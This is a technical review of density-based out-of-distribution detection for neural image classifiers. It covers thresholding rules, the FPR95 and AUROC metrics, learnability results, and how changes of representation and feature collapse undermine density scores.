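# Density-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection: Scoring Functions That Approximate the Density of the Training Data

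## What a density-based detector does

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data, so that a backup system or a person can take over. Density-based methods estimate how dense the training data are around an input, and reject the input if the density is low.

An image classifier shows why a detector is needed. Suppose a network has learned to sort small photographs into ten kinds of object, and it receives a close-up of a house number. None of the ten labels is right, but the network has no output for "none of these". Its ten probabilities must sum to one, so some class gets the highest probability, often by a wide margin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that the top class for such a network had an average probability of 94.9% on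 ordinary test photographs and 80.0% on house numbers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show one house number for which the top class has a probability of 99%.

The photographs and the house numbers come from two of the standard datasets in this field, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Four datasets come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
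- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same total, but 100 classes of 600 images each, from beavers to lawn-mowers.
- SVHN consists of more than 600,000 digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, cropped from Street View pictures of house numbers.
- ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories when Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, described it. Papers that say "ImageNet" usually mean the challenge subset, which has 1,000 classes and, in its 2012 edition, 1,431,167 images.

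### The ideal rule

A density is a function over the space of possible inputs whose integral over a region gives the probability that an input falls in that region. For a small region, this probability is roughly the density times the region's size. The density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a quantity distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 throughout that interval, though the probability of any exact value is zero.

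p_in denotes the density of the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). In most tests the OOD inputs are images of classes absent from training. These labels describe which distribution an input came from, which cannot always be determined from its density. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives an example in which the training distribution is cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, but a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an unusual draw from the training distribution. Both may have low density, and a detector that uses only the density cannot tell them apart.

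*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives the rule a detector would follow if p_in were known. The detector would accept a new input x as ID if p_in(x) ≥ λ and declare it OOD otherwise. The threshold λ is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

For a single number with a standard normal distribution, about 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and the density at both ends of that interval is 0.058. So λ is 0.058, and the rule rejects anything further than 1.96 from zero. Other regions also hold 95% of the probability, such as everything above −1.645, but that region is infinitely long and would include a value of 50. In *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, Clémençon and Thomas (2017) state the general result that thresholding the density yields the smallest region that holds a given share of the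 probability. A small region is useful if unfamiliar inputs could turn up anywhere, but that assumption needs separate justification.

Setting λ requires no OOD data. Given 1,000 ID inputs, one sorts their values and puts λ at the 51st lowest, so that 950 pass. *DSDE* (2024), a paper on choosing among detectors, defines the threshold as a quantile of the ID values in this way and treats the decision as a statistical test. A new input's p-value is then the share of ID inputs with lower values. Choosing λ this way also fixes the false-alarm rate in advance at one ID input in twenty, however good the detector is. The level need not be 95%. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* recommends a stricter level where a miss would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, and a looser one for monitoring large streams of data, where false alarms accumulate.

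### A score only has to get the order right

Nobody knows p_in for photographs, so a detector uses a scoring function, or score, in its place. This is a computable function S that gives each input one number, higher for inputs more like the training data. The most direct choice is to fit a density to the training sample and threshold the fitted density, as the thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) describes.

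The rule depends only on which inputs score at or above the threshold, not on the density's actual values. In the normal example, the inputs within 1.96 of zero still pass if we replace the density with its logarithm and λ with log λ, which is −2.84, or if we replace the density with −x² and the threshold with −3.84. In general, if T is a strictly increasing function, T(p_in(x)) ≥ T(λ) exactly when p_in(x) ≥ λ, so a score of the form T(p_in) gives the same detector as the density at every threshold. Clémençon and Thomas prove something close to the converse. They judge a score by how much volume it has to accept to capture each share of the ID data, and the best scores on that criterion are strictly increasing functions of the density almost everywhere that data occur.

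(In statistics a "scoring rule" usually means a formula for grading probability forecasts, which is not what is meant here, although Limnios, Noiry and Clémençon (2021), in *Learning to Rank Anomalies*, do use the phrase for ranking functions of the present kind.)

Many papers define the score more strictly than by requiring it to rank inputs in the same order as the density. Morteza and Li want a score "proportional to the data density", and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) write S(x) ∝ p(x) in *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Taken literally, that would rule out the log-density, which hardly anyone wants to rule out. The proof of Morteza and Li's own first lemma requires only the same ranking. Their score is the log-density plus a constant, and they prove that it reproduces the ideal detector once the threshold moves from λ to log(kβλ),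 where k is the number of classes and β is a constant of their Gaussian model.

The loose wording matters when a paper argues against a score. Showing that the score is not proportional to the density establishes nothing about its detections, so the paper has to give two inputs that the score ranks in the wrong order.

A yes-or-no decision at one fixed threshold λ also doesn't require a correct ranking, only that each input's score falls on the correct side of λ. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out that estimating a full density amounts to estimating the accepted region for every possible threshold and then using only one, so this approach generally needs the most data. However, its graded scores let a person look at the strangest inputs first.

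### What a trained network supplies

A classifier ends by computing one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probability of class y is exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i), where f_i is the logit of class i. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 8, 1 and 0 give the top class 99.9%, and so do logits of 2, −5 and −6. Because exponentials grow fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

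The features are a vector of activations inside the network, usually from the layer just before the logits. A post-hoc score is computed from a trained network without retraining it. *SABRE* (2026) notes that post-hoc detectors avoid the cost and instability of another round of training. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds that they generally do not reduce accuracy on ID data.

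Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the simplest post-hoc score, the top softmax probability. It does better than the figures for noise and house numbers might suggest, because a detector only needs OOD inputs to get lower confidence than ID inputs, and on average they do. However, it does not rank inputs by density, and in Morteza and Li's example it puts inputs in the wrong order. Their toy data are single numbers from two equally common classes, each normal with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. At x = 2, in the middle of a class, the top softmax probability is 0.9997. At x = 5 it is higher still, although the density is 90 times lower. At x = 0, halfway between the classes, it drops to its minimum of 0.5, although the density is 24 times what it is at x = 5. Any threshold that accepts x = 0 therefore also accepts x = 5.

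### Measuring a score: FPR95 and AUROC

Papers evaluate scores with two numbers. One is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. These errors are called false positives because ID is by convention the "positive" class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, reports a drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% as its main result.

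AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. A value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score above ID inputs. For example, when Hein and colleagues optimised noise images to raise their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, using that confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 3.5% against those images.

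Both numbers are easy to compute by hand for six ID inputs and four OOD inputs:

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs. Five of six is only 83%, so the threshold must accept all six, which sets it at 3. Two of the four OOD inputs, with scores of 7 and 4, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%.

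AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. Six ID inputs and four OOD inputs make 24 pairs. The OOD input at 7 has three ID inputs above it, the one at 4 has five, and the ones at 2 and 1 have six each. That gives 20 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 83.3%.

Squaring every score changes neither FPR95 nor AUROC, because the order stays the same. Suppose instead that the lowest-scoring ID input scored 4.5 rather than 3. FPR95 would halve to 25%, because the threshold would exclude the OOD input that scored 4, while AUROC would rise by only about 4 points, to 87.5%. FPR95 changes more because its threshold depends on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs.

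The same thing happens at full scale. Using top softmax probability to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, Hein and colleagues got an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 78.3%. Liu and colleagues used the same score and datasets with a different network and got 91.9% and 48.5%. Their AUROC was about 7 points higher, but their FPR95 was about 30 points lower. A result therefore depends on the network as much as on the score, so comparing scores across papers that trained different networks is risky.

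### Where the density estimate comes from

A detector can estimate density directly from an image's pixels. A CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and some generative models assign an explicit density to the whole list. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) names autoregressive and flow-based models as the two kinds in use. This approach needs no class labels, but it needs a model trained for the purpose.

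The other options start from an existing classifier. Zhang and colleagues divide them into logit-based and feature-based estimates. A logit-based estimate takes the network's logits (ten numbers for a CIFAR-10 network) and treats the logarithm of their summed exponentials as a log-density, up to a constant. A feature-based estimate assumes a family of distributions for the feature vectors, such as one Gaussian per class, and fits it to the training images' features. These vectors have 256 entries in Zhang and colleagues' networks. Because the fitted density is over features, two images with the same features get the same value, however different their pixels are. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues for using features because scores that read only the logits ignore the statistics of the ID features, which can make them less reliable.

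## Why unfamiliar data is expected to have low density

A density-based detector rejects inputs from sparse regions because its designers expect unfamiliar data to fall there. Some papers treat this as part of the meaning of "out-of-distribution". *CONJNORM* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) states that OOD data diverge from ID data in their density distributions "by definition", and that this makes an estimated density "an ideal metric for discrimination". Zhang and colleagues begin their argument for density-based scores with almost the same sentence.

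The definition of OOD data guarantees only that their density, p_out, is a different function from p_in. OOD points can still fall where p_in is high.

Suppose the ID data are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The distributions clearly differ, since the OOD density at zero is ten times the ID density, but nearly all OOD points lie within 0.3 of zero, where p_in is highest. At the usual 95% threshold, the ideal rule accepts everything within 1.96 of zero. That includes practically every OOD input, so its FPR95 is 100%.

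The AUROC is just as bad, at 6.3%. Ranking by p_in means ranking by closeness to zero, so the AUROC is the probability that a random ID point lies closer to zero than a random OOD point, which is (2/π)·arctan(0.1). A better density estimate wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the true p_in. Someone who knew about the narrow spike could separate the two kinds of data easily by reversing the score, which would give an AUROC of 93.7%.

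If the OOD data has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the density score has an AUROC of 93.7% without being reversed. The distributions differ in both cases, so the definition applies to both and can't be the reason the density score works.

Real images can also receive higher density when they are unfamiliar than when they are familiar. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) used the likelihood from Glow, a generative model, to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers and measured an AUROC of 6.9%, where chance would give 50%. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, are more careful than the papers that treat the low density of OOD data as true by definition. They call it an expectation that high-dimensional data do not always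 meet, and add that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection.

### When the density is the best possible score

The argument for thresholding the density goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop was concerned that inputs unlike the training data can cause errors when neural networks are in routine industrial use, and tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) restates and extends the argument.

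Suppose a share α of the inputs a system meets is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD is

α·p_out(x) / (α·p_out(x) + (1 − α)·p_in(x)).

The posterior probability that x is OOD exceeds one half when α·p_out(x) > (1 − α)·p_in(x). Bishop assumes that novel data are uniform over some region of input space and absent elsewhere. If the region has volume V, then p_out(x) = 1/V throughout it, and the rule is to reject x if p_in(x) < α/((1 − α)V). The right-hand side is the same for every x, so the best decision is to threshold the ID density at λ = α/((1 − α)V).

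For example, let the ID data be standard normal and the OOD data uniform between −10 and 10, so that the OOD density 1/V is 0.05. If half of all inputs are OOD, the threshold is 0.05 and the detector accepts everything within 2.04 of zero. If only a tenth are OOD, the threshold drops to 0.0056 and the detector accepts everything within 2.92. The share of OOD inputs changes the threshold but not the ranking, so inputs can be ranked even when the share is unknown, as it usually is.

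Thresholding the density gives the smallest region that contains a given share of the ID data. If OOD data are uniform, the share of them that a detector accepts is the volume of its accepted region divided by V, so the smallest region accepts the smallest share of OOD data.

The general result behind this is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns tests that choose between two known distributions. Among all detectors that accept a given share of ID inputs, say 95%, none accepts fewer OOD inputs than the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x).

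Suppose a detector accepts a small patch of input space where the ratio of ID density to OOD density is 2 and rejects another where it is 3, and each patch holds 1% of the ID data. The accepted patch then holds 0.5% of the OOD data and the rejected patch 0.33%. Accepting the second patch instead of the first would keep the same amount of ID data and let in less OOD data. A detector can be improved this way unless it already accepts the patches with the highest ratios.

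Järve and colleagues extend this to AUROC. Thresholding the likelihood ratio accepts the fewest OOD inputs at every ID acceptance rate. AUROC is one minus the average share of OOD inputs accepted across those rates, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. The ID density has the same AUROC if it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio.

For that to happen, the ratio must be a function of p_in alone:

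p_in(x)/p_out(x) = g(p_in(x)).

Two inputs with the same ID density must then have the same OOD density. A constant p_out satisfies this. The ratio is then V·p_in(x), which ranks inputs exactly as p_in does.

The function g must also be increasing. The paper's text mentions a monotone relationship, but its equation requires only "some scalar function". The narrow spike satisfies the equation because both densities depend only on the distance from zero, but its ratio is 0.1·exp(49.5x²), which is lowest where p_in is highest.

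### How much of the uniformity assumption is needed

Bishop's assumption that unfamiliar data is uniformly distributed is strange for images if taken literally. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the space of CIFAR-sized images is a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A uniform draw from that cube gives every pixel its own random colour, so the result looks like television static. A score that is optimal for detecting static is not guaranteed to be optimal for detecting images of house numbers.

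Järve and colleagues offer the assumption that OOD data is uniformly distributed mainly as a default for someone with no idea where that data will appear. They note that someone who has some idea can do much better by training on examples of likely outliers.

The density is an optimal score whenever the ratio p_in/p_out increases with p_in, so the OOD distribution does not have to be uniform. The table lists several OOD distributions for the same standard normal ID data. The last column gives the AUROC of the likelihood ratio, which is the highest any score can achieve.

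| OOD data | AUROC of p_in | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 6.3% | 93.7% |

Density is still the best possible score when the OOD data follow the wide normal distribution, even though that distribution is far from uniform and peaks in the same place as the ID data. This is because the OOD data thin out more slowly than the ID data away from zero. For normal distributions centred at zero, this holds whenever the OOD spread is larger than the ID spread, and the ranking reverses whenever it is smaller.

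With a shifted mean, the density is useful but not optimal. If the OOD data are centered around 3, the best score is −x, but the density also gives low scores to ID points far to the left, where hardly any OOD data fall. This lowers AUROC by 1.6 points when the means are 3 apart and by 12.5 points when they are 1 apart, so a density score can lose the most on data that closely resemble the training data. A sample of ID data does not indicate which row of the table applies.

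Järve and colleagues conjecture that the space can always be transformed so that the OOD data become uniform, and leave the question to future work. This seems right for a single OOD distribution with a density. In one dimension, replacing each x with the share of OOD data below it spreads the OOD data evenly between 0 and 1. Similar constructions work in higher dimensions.

Stretching the space changes densities, so the ID density at a point in the new coordinates equals p_in(x)/p_out(x). For the narrow spike, this ratio is 0.1 in the middle of the interval and very large towards the ends. OOD data therefore have low ID density in these coordinates, and thresholding that density gives the full 93.7%.

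Building this transformation requires knowing p_out. The density it produces is the likelihood ratio, so anyone who could build the transformation would already have the best detector. The transformation also works for only one OOD distribution, because two distributions that the same invertible map makes uniform must be identical. The conjecture may therefore be true but of little help to someone who has only ID data. It would be more useful if a network trained on ID data happened to spread many kinds of OOD data evenly over its feature space, but whether this happens has to be tested experimentally.

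### Defining OOD as "outside the support"

OOD inputs have low density by definition if OOD is instead defined using the support of the ID distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs where p_in is above zero. Yoon and colleagues count an input as OOD only if it lies outside this set, so the ID distribution could never have produced it. Every OOD input then has zero density, every ID input has positive density, and a detector using the exact p_in would make no mistakes.

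This changes which inputs are OOD. The narrow spike no longer qualifies, since every point in it could be drawn from the ID distribution. A normal density is positive everywhere, so no input is OOD relative to normal ID data, including the value 50. Likewise, a Gaussian fitted to a network's features never has zero density, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

In theory, the definition separates the LaPerm cat from the dog because the cat has a tiny density and the dog has none, but no finite sample can distinguish a tiny density from zero. In practice, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, researchers use their own knowledge of what the images show to decide which test datasets are OOD.

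*GradPCA* (2025) also adopts a support-based view and supports it partly with a "no free lunch" theorem. For any detector and any ID distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, if all the OOD data lies inside the region the detector accepts, the detector is wrong about every OOD input. If half of all inputs are OOD, it is therefore right at most half the time. The paper argues that supports are closer to the practical aim of finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail. That seems only partly right, since a model can also fail on a rare but possible ID input.

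### What a detector can learn from ID data alone

The "no free lunch" theorem allows the OOD distribution to be chosen after the detector. Detection might improve if the possible distributions are restricted and there is enough ID data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when that is possible. Learning theorists already knew a version of this problem. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that binary OOD detection amounts to learning from positive examples only, which Natarajan began studying in 1987.

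In the simplest case, there is one ID class. A learning algorithm takes n ID inputs and selects a detector from a fixed set, such as all the detectors a given neural network can represent. A detector's risk is its error rate on test data, a fraction α of which is OOD. OOD detection is learnable if, as n grows, the expected risk of the selected detector approaches the lowest risk of any detector in the set, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

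If every pair is allowed, Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all detectors in the collection make the same decisions. The cause is overlap, meaning regions where both distributions have positive density. Take the standard normal ID data again, with OOD data around 3:

- If α is close to 0, accepting everything is almost free of error.
- If α is close to 1, rejecting everything is.
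- At α = 0.5 the best detector accepts everything below 1.5, and it errs on 6.7% of inputs.

The lowest possible risk therefore starts near zero, rises and comes back down as α increases. A learner with only ID data gets no information about α, so it picks the same detector whatever α is. The risk of a fixed detector is linear in α, so it cannot match this curve. Fang and colleagues plotted these lines for the energy score, with up to 25,000 training inputs, and the lines could not match the curve when the distributions overlapped.

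This is a demanding standard. Accepting everything below 1.5 gives an error rate of 6.7% at every value of α. Many users would be happy with that, but it fails the standard because a detector that accepted everything would make no errors at α = 0. So the theorem rules out matching the best detector in every situation, but it does not show that detection is useless.

The unknown α is only part of the difficulty. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Suppose the OOD data might be centred around 3 or around −3. The best score is −x in one case and x in the other, with an AUROC of 98.3% each time. The ID data are identical in both cases, so the learner has to return the same score for both, and no single score averages more than 96.7%. The ID density achieves that average, so it is the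 best compromise when the side on which the OOD data will appear is unknown. This is perhaps a better defence of density scores than the "by definition" claim.

Ruling out overlap doesn't fix everything. Even if the ID and OOD supports never meet, Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- The collection has a finite VC dimension, so there is a limit to how many points its detectors can label in every possible way.
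- For every input, at least one detector in the collection rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a detector can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when inputs are continuous. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold their softmax or energy scores, a large enough network makes detection learnable with separate supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images at the usual 256 levels has about 7,400 digits, so we can infer little from finiteness alone about how much data a learner would need.

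Their more useful positive results restrict the distributions. One requires the collection to contain an error-free detector, and an equal mixture of ID and OOD data to cover a fixed, finite region with a density between 1/b and b, for some constant b. The OOD data must therefore fill whatever part of the region the ID data leave empty, evenly to within a constant factor, which is a looser form of Bishop's uniformity. Another result shows that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds on far-OOD data, given enough data, if the input space is closed and bounded and the OOD data keep a minimum distance from the ID support. For near-OOD data, such as CIFAR-100 images against CIFAR-10, they suspect that overlap may make detection unlearnable, but they leave the question open.

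In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the standard for learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Separate supports are still not enough for learnability, even if the learner may choose any detector. A finite sample leaves gaps between its points. A detector that accepts the gaps misses some permitted OOD distribution that lies entirely within them, while one that rejects the gaps may reject most future ID data. When half of the test inputs are OOD, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below 25%. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that error-free detectors and a finite VC dimension would together be enough.

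Assuming that the ID density is smooth does help. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that it is Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at two points a distance d apart differ by at most C·d^γ, for constants C and γ that the learner knows in advance. When the ID and OOD supports are separate, p_in is zero at every OOD point, so it is at most C·d^γ at a distance d from one. If C and γ are both 1, for example, an input with an ID density of 0.2 is at least 0.2 away from any OOD input. A learner can therefore estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, with a fixed bound on the amount of data needed if the ID support also has a known maximum diameter.

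Of these results, this one comes closest to justifying what density-based detectors do, and it holds even if OOD data are not uniform. However, it assumes that no OOD input falls inside the ID support, and it requires values of C and γ that nobody has for photographs.

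## How the choice of representation changes the density

Garov and Chaudhuri's constants C and γ depend on how one measures the distance between two images. Similarly, the density depends on the coordinates used to represent an image, because density is probability per unit of volume. A file can record the same photograph as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness. A set of photographs that fills a large volume in one system may fill a small volume in the other, so the density of the data is only defined once the coordinates are specified.

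### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose x has density p_X, and z = f(x) is another way of recording the same point, where f is invertible and differentiable. A short interval of length dx around x holds a probability of about p_X(x)·dx. The map f stretches the interval to a length of |f′(x)|·dx, but the probability inside stays the same. Dividing one by the other gives the density of z:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

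With several coordinates, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces |f′(x)|. It is the factor by which f scales volume near x. The density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f squeezes them together.

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it does not change the ranking of points by density. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 therefore makes no difference to a detector that uses the exact density.

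Non-linear maps can change how points rank by density. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and let z = x³. The derivative is 3x², so the density of z is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x). The density of x increases with x, while the density of z decreases with x, so the ranking reverses.

| x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.33 |
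| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.74 |

Cubing x completely reverses the ranking, even though it loses no information, since a cube root recovers every x. At the usual 95% threshold, a detector with the exact density of x rejects values of x below 0.224, while one with the exact density of x³ rejects values of x above 0.975, so they reject none of the same points.

If the OOD data are uniform in x, the first detector has an AUROC of 66.7% and the second 33.3%. Bishop's condition that OOD data be uniform therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, because data that are uniform in x are not uniform in x³. Cubing x divides both the ID and OOD densities by 3x², so the likelihood ratio is 2x in either coordinate.

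### What a perfect density estimate leaves open

Researchers had mostly blamed the failures of density scores on poor density estimates. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) ask whether thresholding a perfect estimate would find the outliers.

Le Lan and Dinh argue by analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when it is stored as a bitmap, a JPEG or an encrypted file, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should give the same answer for all of them. They propose the same principle for anomaly detection, that with unlimited data and capacity, no continuous, invertible change of representation should alter the result. Three constructions show how badly density scores violate this principle.

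Any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region has a map that makes it uniform. In one dimension, the map replaces x with the share of the data below x. For the density 2x, this share is x², which explains the column of ones in the table. In more dimensions, the map does this to the first coordinate, then to the second given the first, and so on. Every point then has the same density, so a density score can't rank the points. Typicality tests, which accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average, also fail.

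Another construction can produce any ranking. It starts from the density s(x) that each point x should have, where s is continuous and stays above some positive number. It stretches the last coordinate by a factor of p_X(x)/s(x) at each point and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. This divides the density p_X(x) by the same factor, so the new density is s(x). The cube is the special case s(x) = 2/(3x), where the stretch is 3x², and integrating it from 0 to x gives x³.

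Their last construction swaps an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. It does this by twisting a small region around the two points, which requires at least two dimensions. Some generative models learn to map their training data to a standard normal distribution. Such a swap would leave that distribution unchanged, so even a successful mapping doesn't determine which inputs land near the centre.

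The swap leaves the ID distribution unchanged, so a detector based only on that distribution accepts the same locations before and after it. Its decision on each of the two swapped points therefore changes. Any ID-only detector that accepts some points and rejects others violates the principle, whether or not it uses density, so the principle is a poor reason to prefer another ID-only method to density scoring. It is better read as an argument that detectors need knowledge from outside the ID distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh conclude that users should make such prior knowledge explicit.

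So a perfect density estimate does not settle which points are outliers. The constructions prove that density scores fail in some representations, but the scores can still work in others, such as those in which the OOD data are uniform.

### How much ordinary changes of coordinates matter

Nobody designs image formats to mislead detectors, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. They do give an example in which plain RGB values mislead. Nearly all the pixels in their artificial picture are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white specks. But the near-black shades spread over 1,000 units of volume in RGB space, while white occupies one unit, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey also occupies one unit and has a density of 0.0001, so the exact density singles out grey pixels that a viewer would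 hardly notice. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.)

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how the density of real photographs changes when their colours are converted from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. They measured the change in bits per dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image. An equal shift for every image would not change their ranking, but across 20 CIFAR-10 images the shift ranged from 0.18 to 1.76. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in an earlier study was only 1.07, so a change of colour system could plausibly change how a detector classifies some images. Dauncey and colleagues did not run a detector in both systems to count how many.

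Kasieczka and colleagues compared two representations of simulated particle collisions. The first described each collision by the masses of its two main jets, which are sprays of particles. The second used the logarithms of those masses, which physicists often take because the masses cover a wide range. The researchers estimated the density in each representation with a flow-based model and selected the 1% of background events that looked most anomalous. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events.

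A simpler test used standard normal background data and a signal shifted by 1. Replacing each value with the share of background values below it made the background uniform, and the flow-based model could no longer find the signal. A classifier trained to tell pure background from a mixture with 10% signal did equally well in every coordinate system. The classifier's output approximates a likelihood ratio, but training it requires a sample that contains the anomalies.

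Dauncey and colleagues look for invariance without such a sample. They prove that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the generative model's parameters is the same in every representation, because the Jacobian factor does not depend on those parameters. Their score is built from the size of this gradient in each layer of the model. With Glow, the score had an AUROC of 87.5% when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, but only 30.0% when it was trained on small ImageNet images and tested against a dataset of faces, so invariance does not guarantee good detection. The score also still depends on a choice of coordinates, because its last step fits a density to the logarithms of the gradient sizes, and fitting one to the sizes themselves could rank inputs differently.

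### Features as a source of knowledge

One reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that choosing a representation is a way of adding knowledge. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), a review for physicists, treats representation and preprocessing as inductive biases, or built-in assumptions that determine which anomalies a method can find.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A precise model of breed frequencies assigns a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. This difference is useless for detecting other animals. A representation that records only "dog" or "cat" removes the problem by discarding information about breed.

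A classifier's features are one such representation, which training shapes to separate the classes. Järve and colleagues call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent" and suspect that the failures of likelihoods are specific to pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also works outside pixel space, computing likelihoods over the features of a pre-trained network.

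This reply seems right but incomplete, and it has to be tested on each network. Le Lan and Dinh point out that stretching the feature space can make the density rank inputs in any order, even when the features contain only relevant information. This is possible because choosing which information to keep doesn't determine how to scale it.

### What a feature map can discard

Features have a further limit, unrelated to invertible maps: they can discard the information that separates OOD data from ID data. Suppose each input has two coordinates, where the first determines the class and the second is standard normal in every class. A classifier needs only the first, so suppose its single feature is h(x) = x₁. The OOD data have the same first coordinate as the ID data, but their second coordinate is centred at 10.

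The density separates the two kinds of data almost perfectly in the original coordinates, but in feature space they have identical distributions, so the AUROC is 50% and FPR95 is 95%. Neither a better density estimate nor the likelihood ratio of the features can help. Scores based on the logits fail too, because the network computes its logits from the features.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this problem feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs to the same regions of feature space as ID inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any distinct inputs that share the same features, and connects it with neural collapse, the tendency of features within a class to converge on a single point. Shared features harm a detector only when an OOD input has the same features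 as ID inputs, such as when a dog gets the same features as the cats in the training data.

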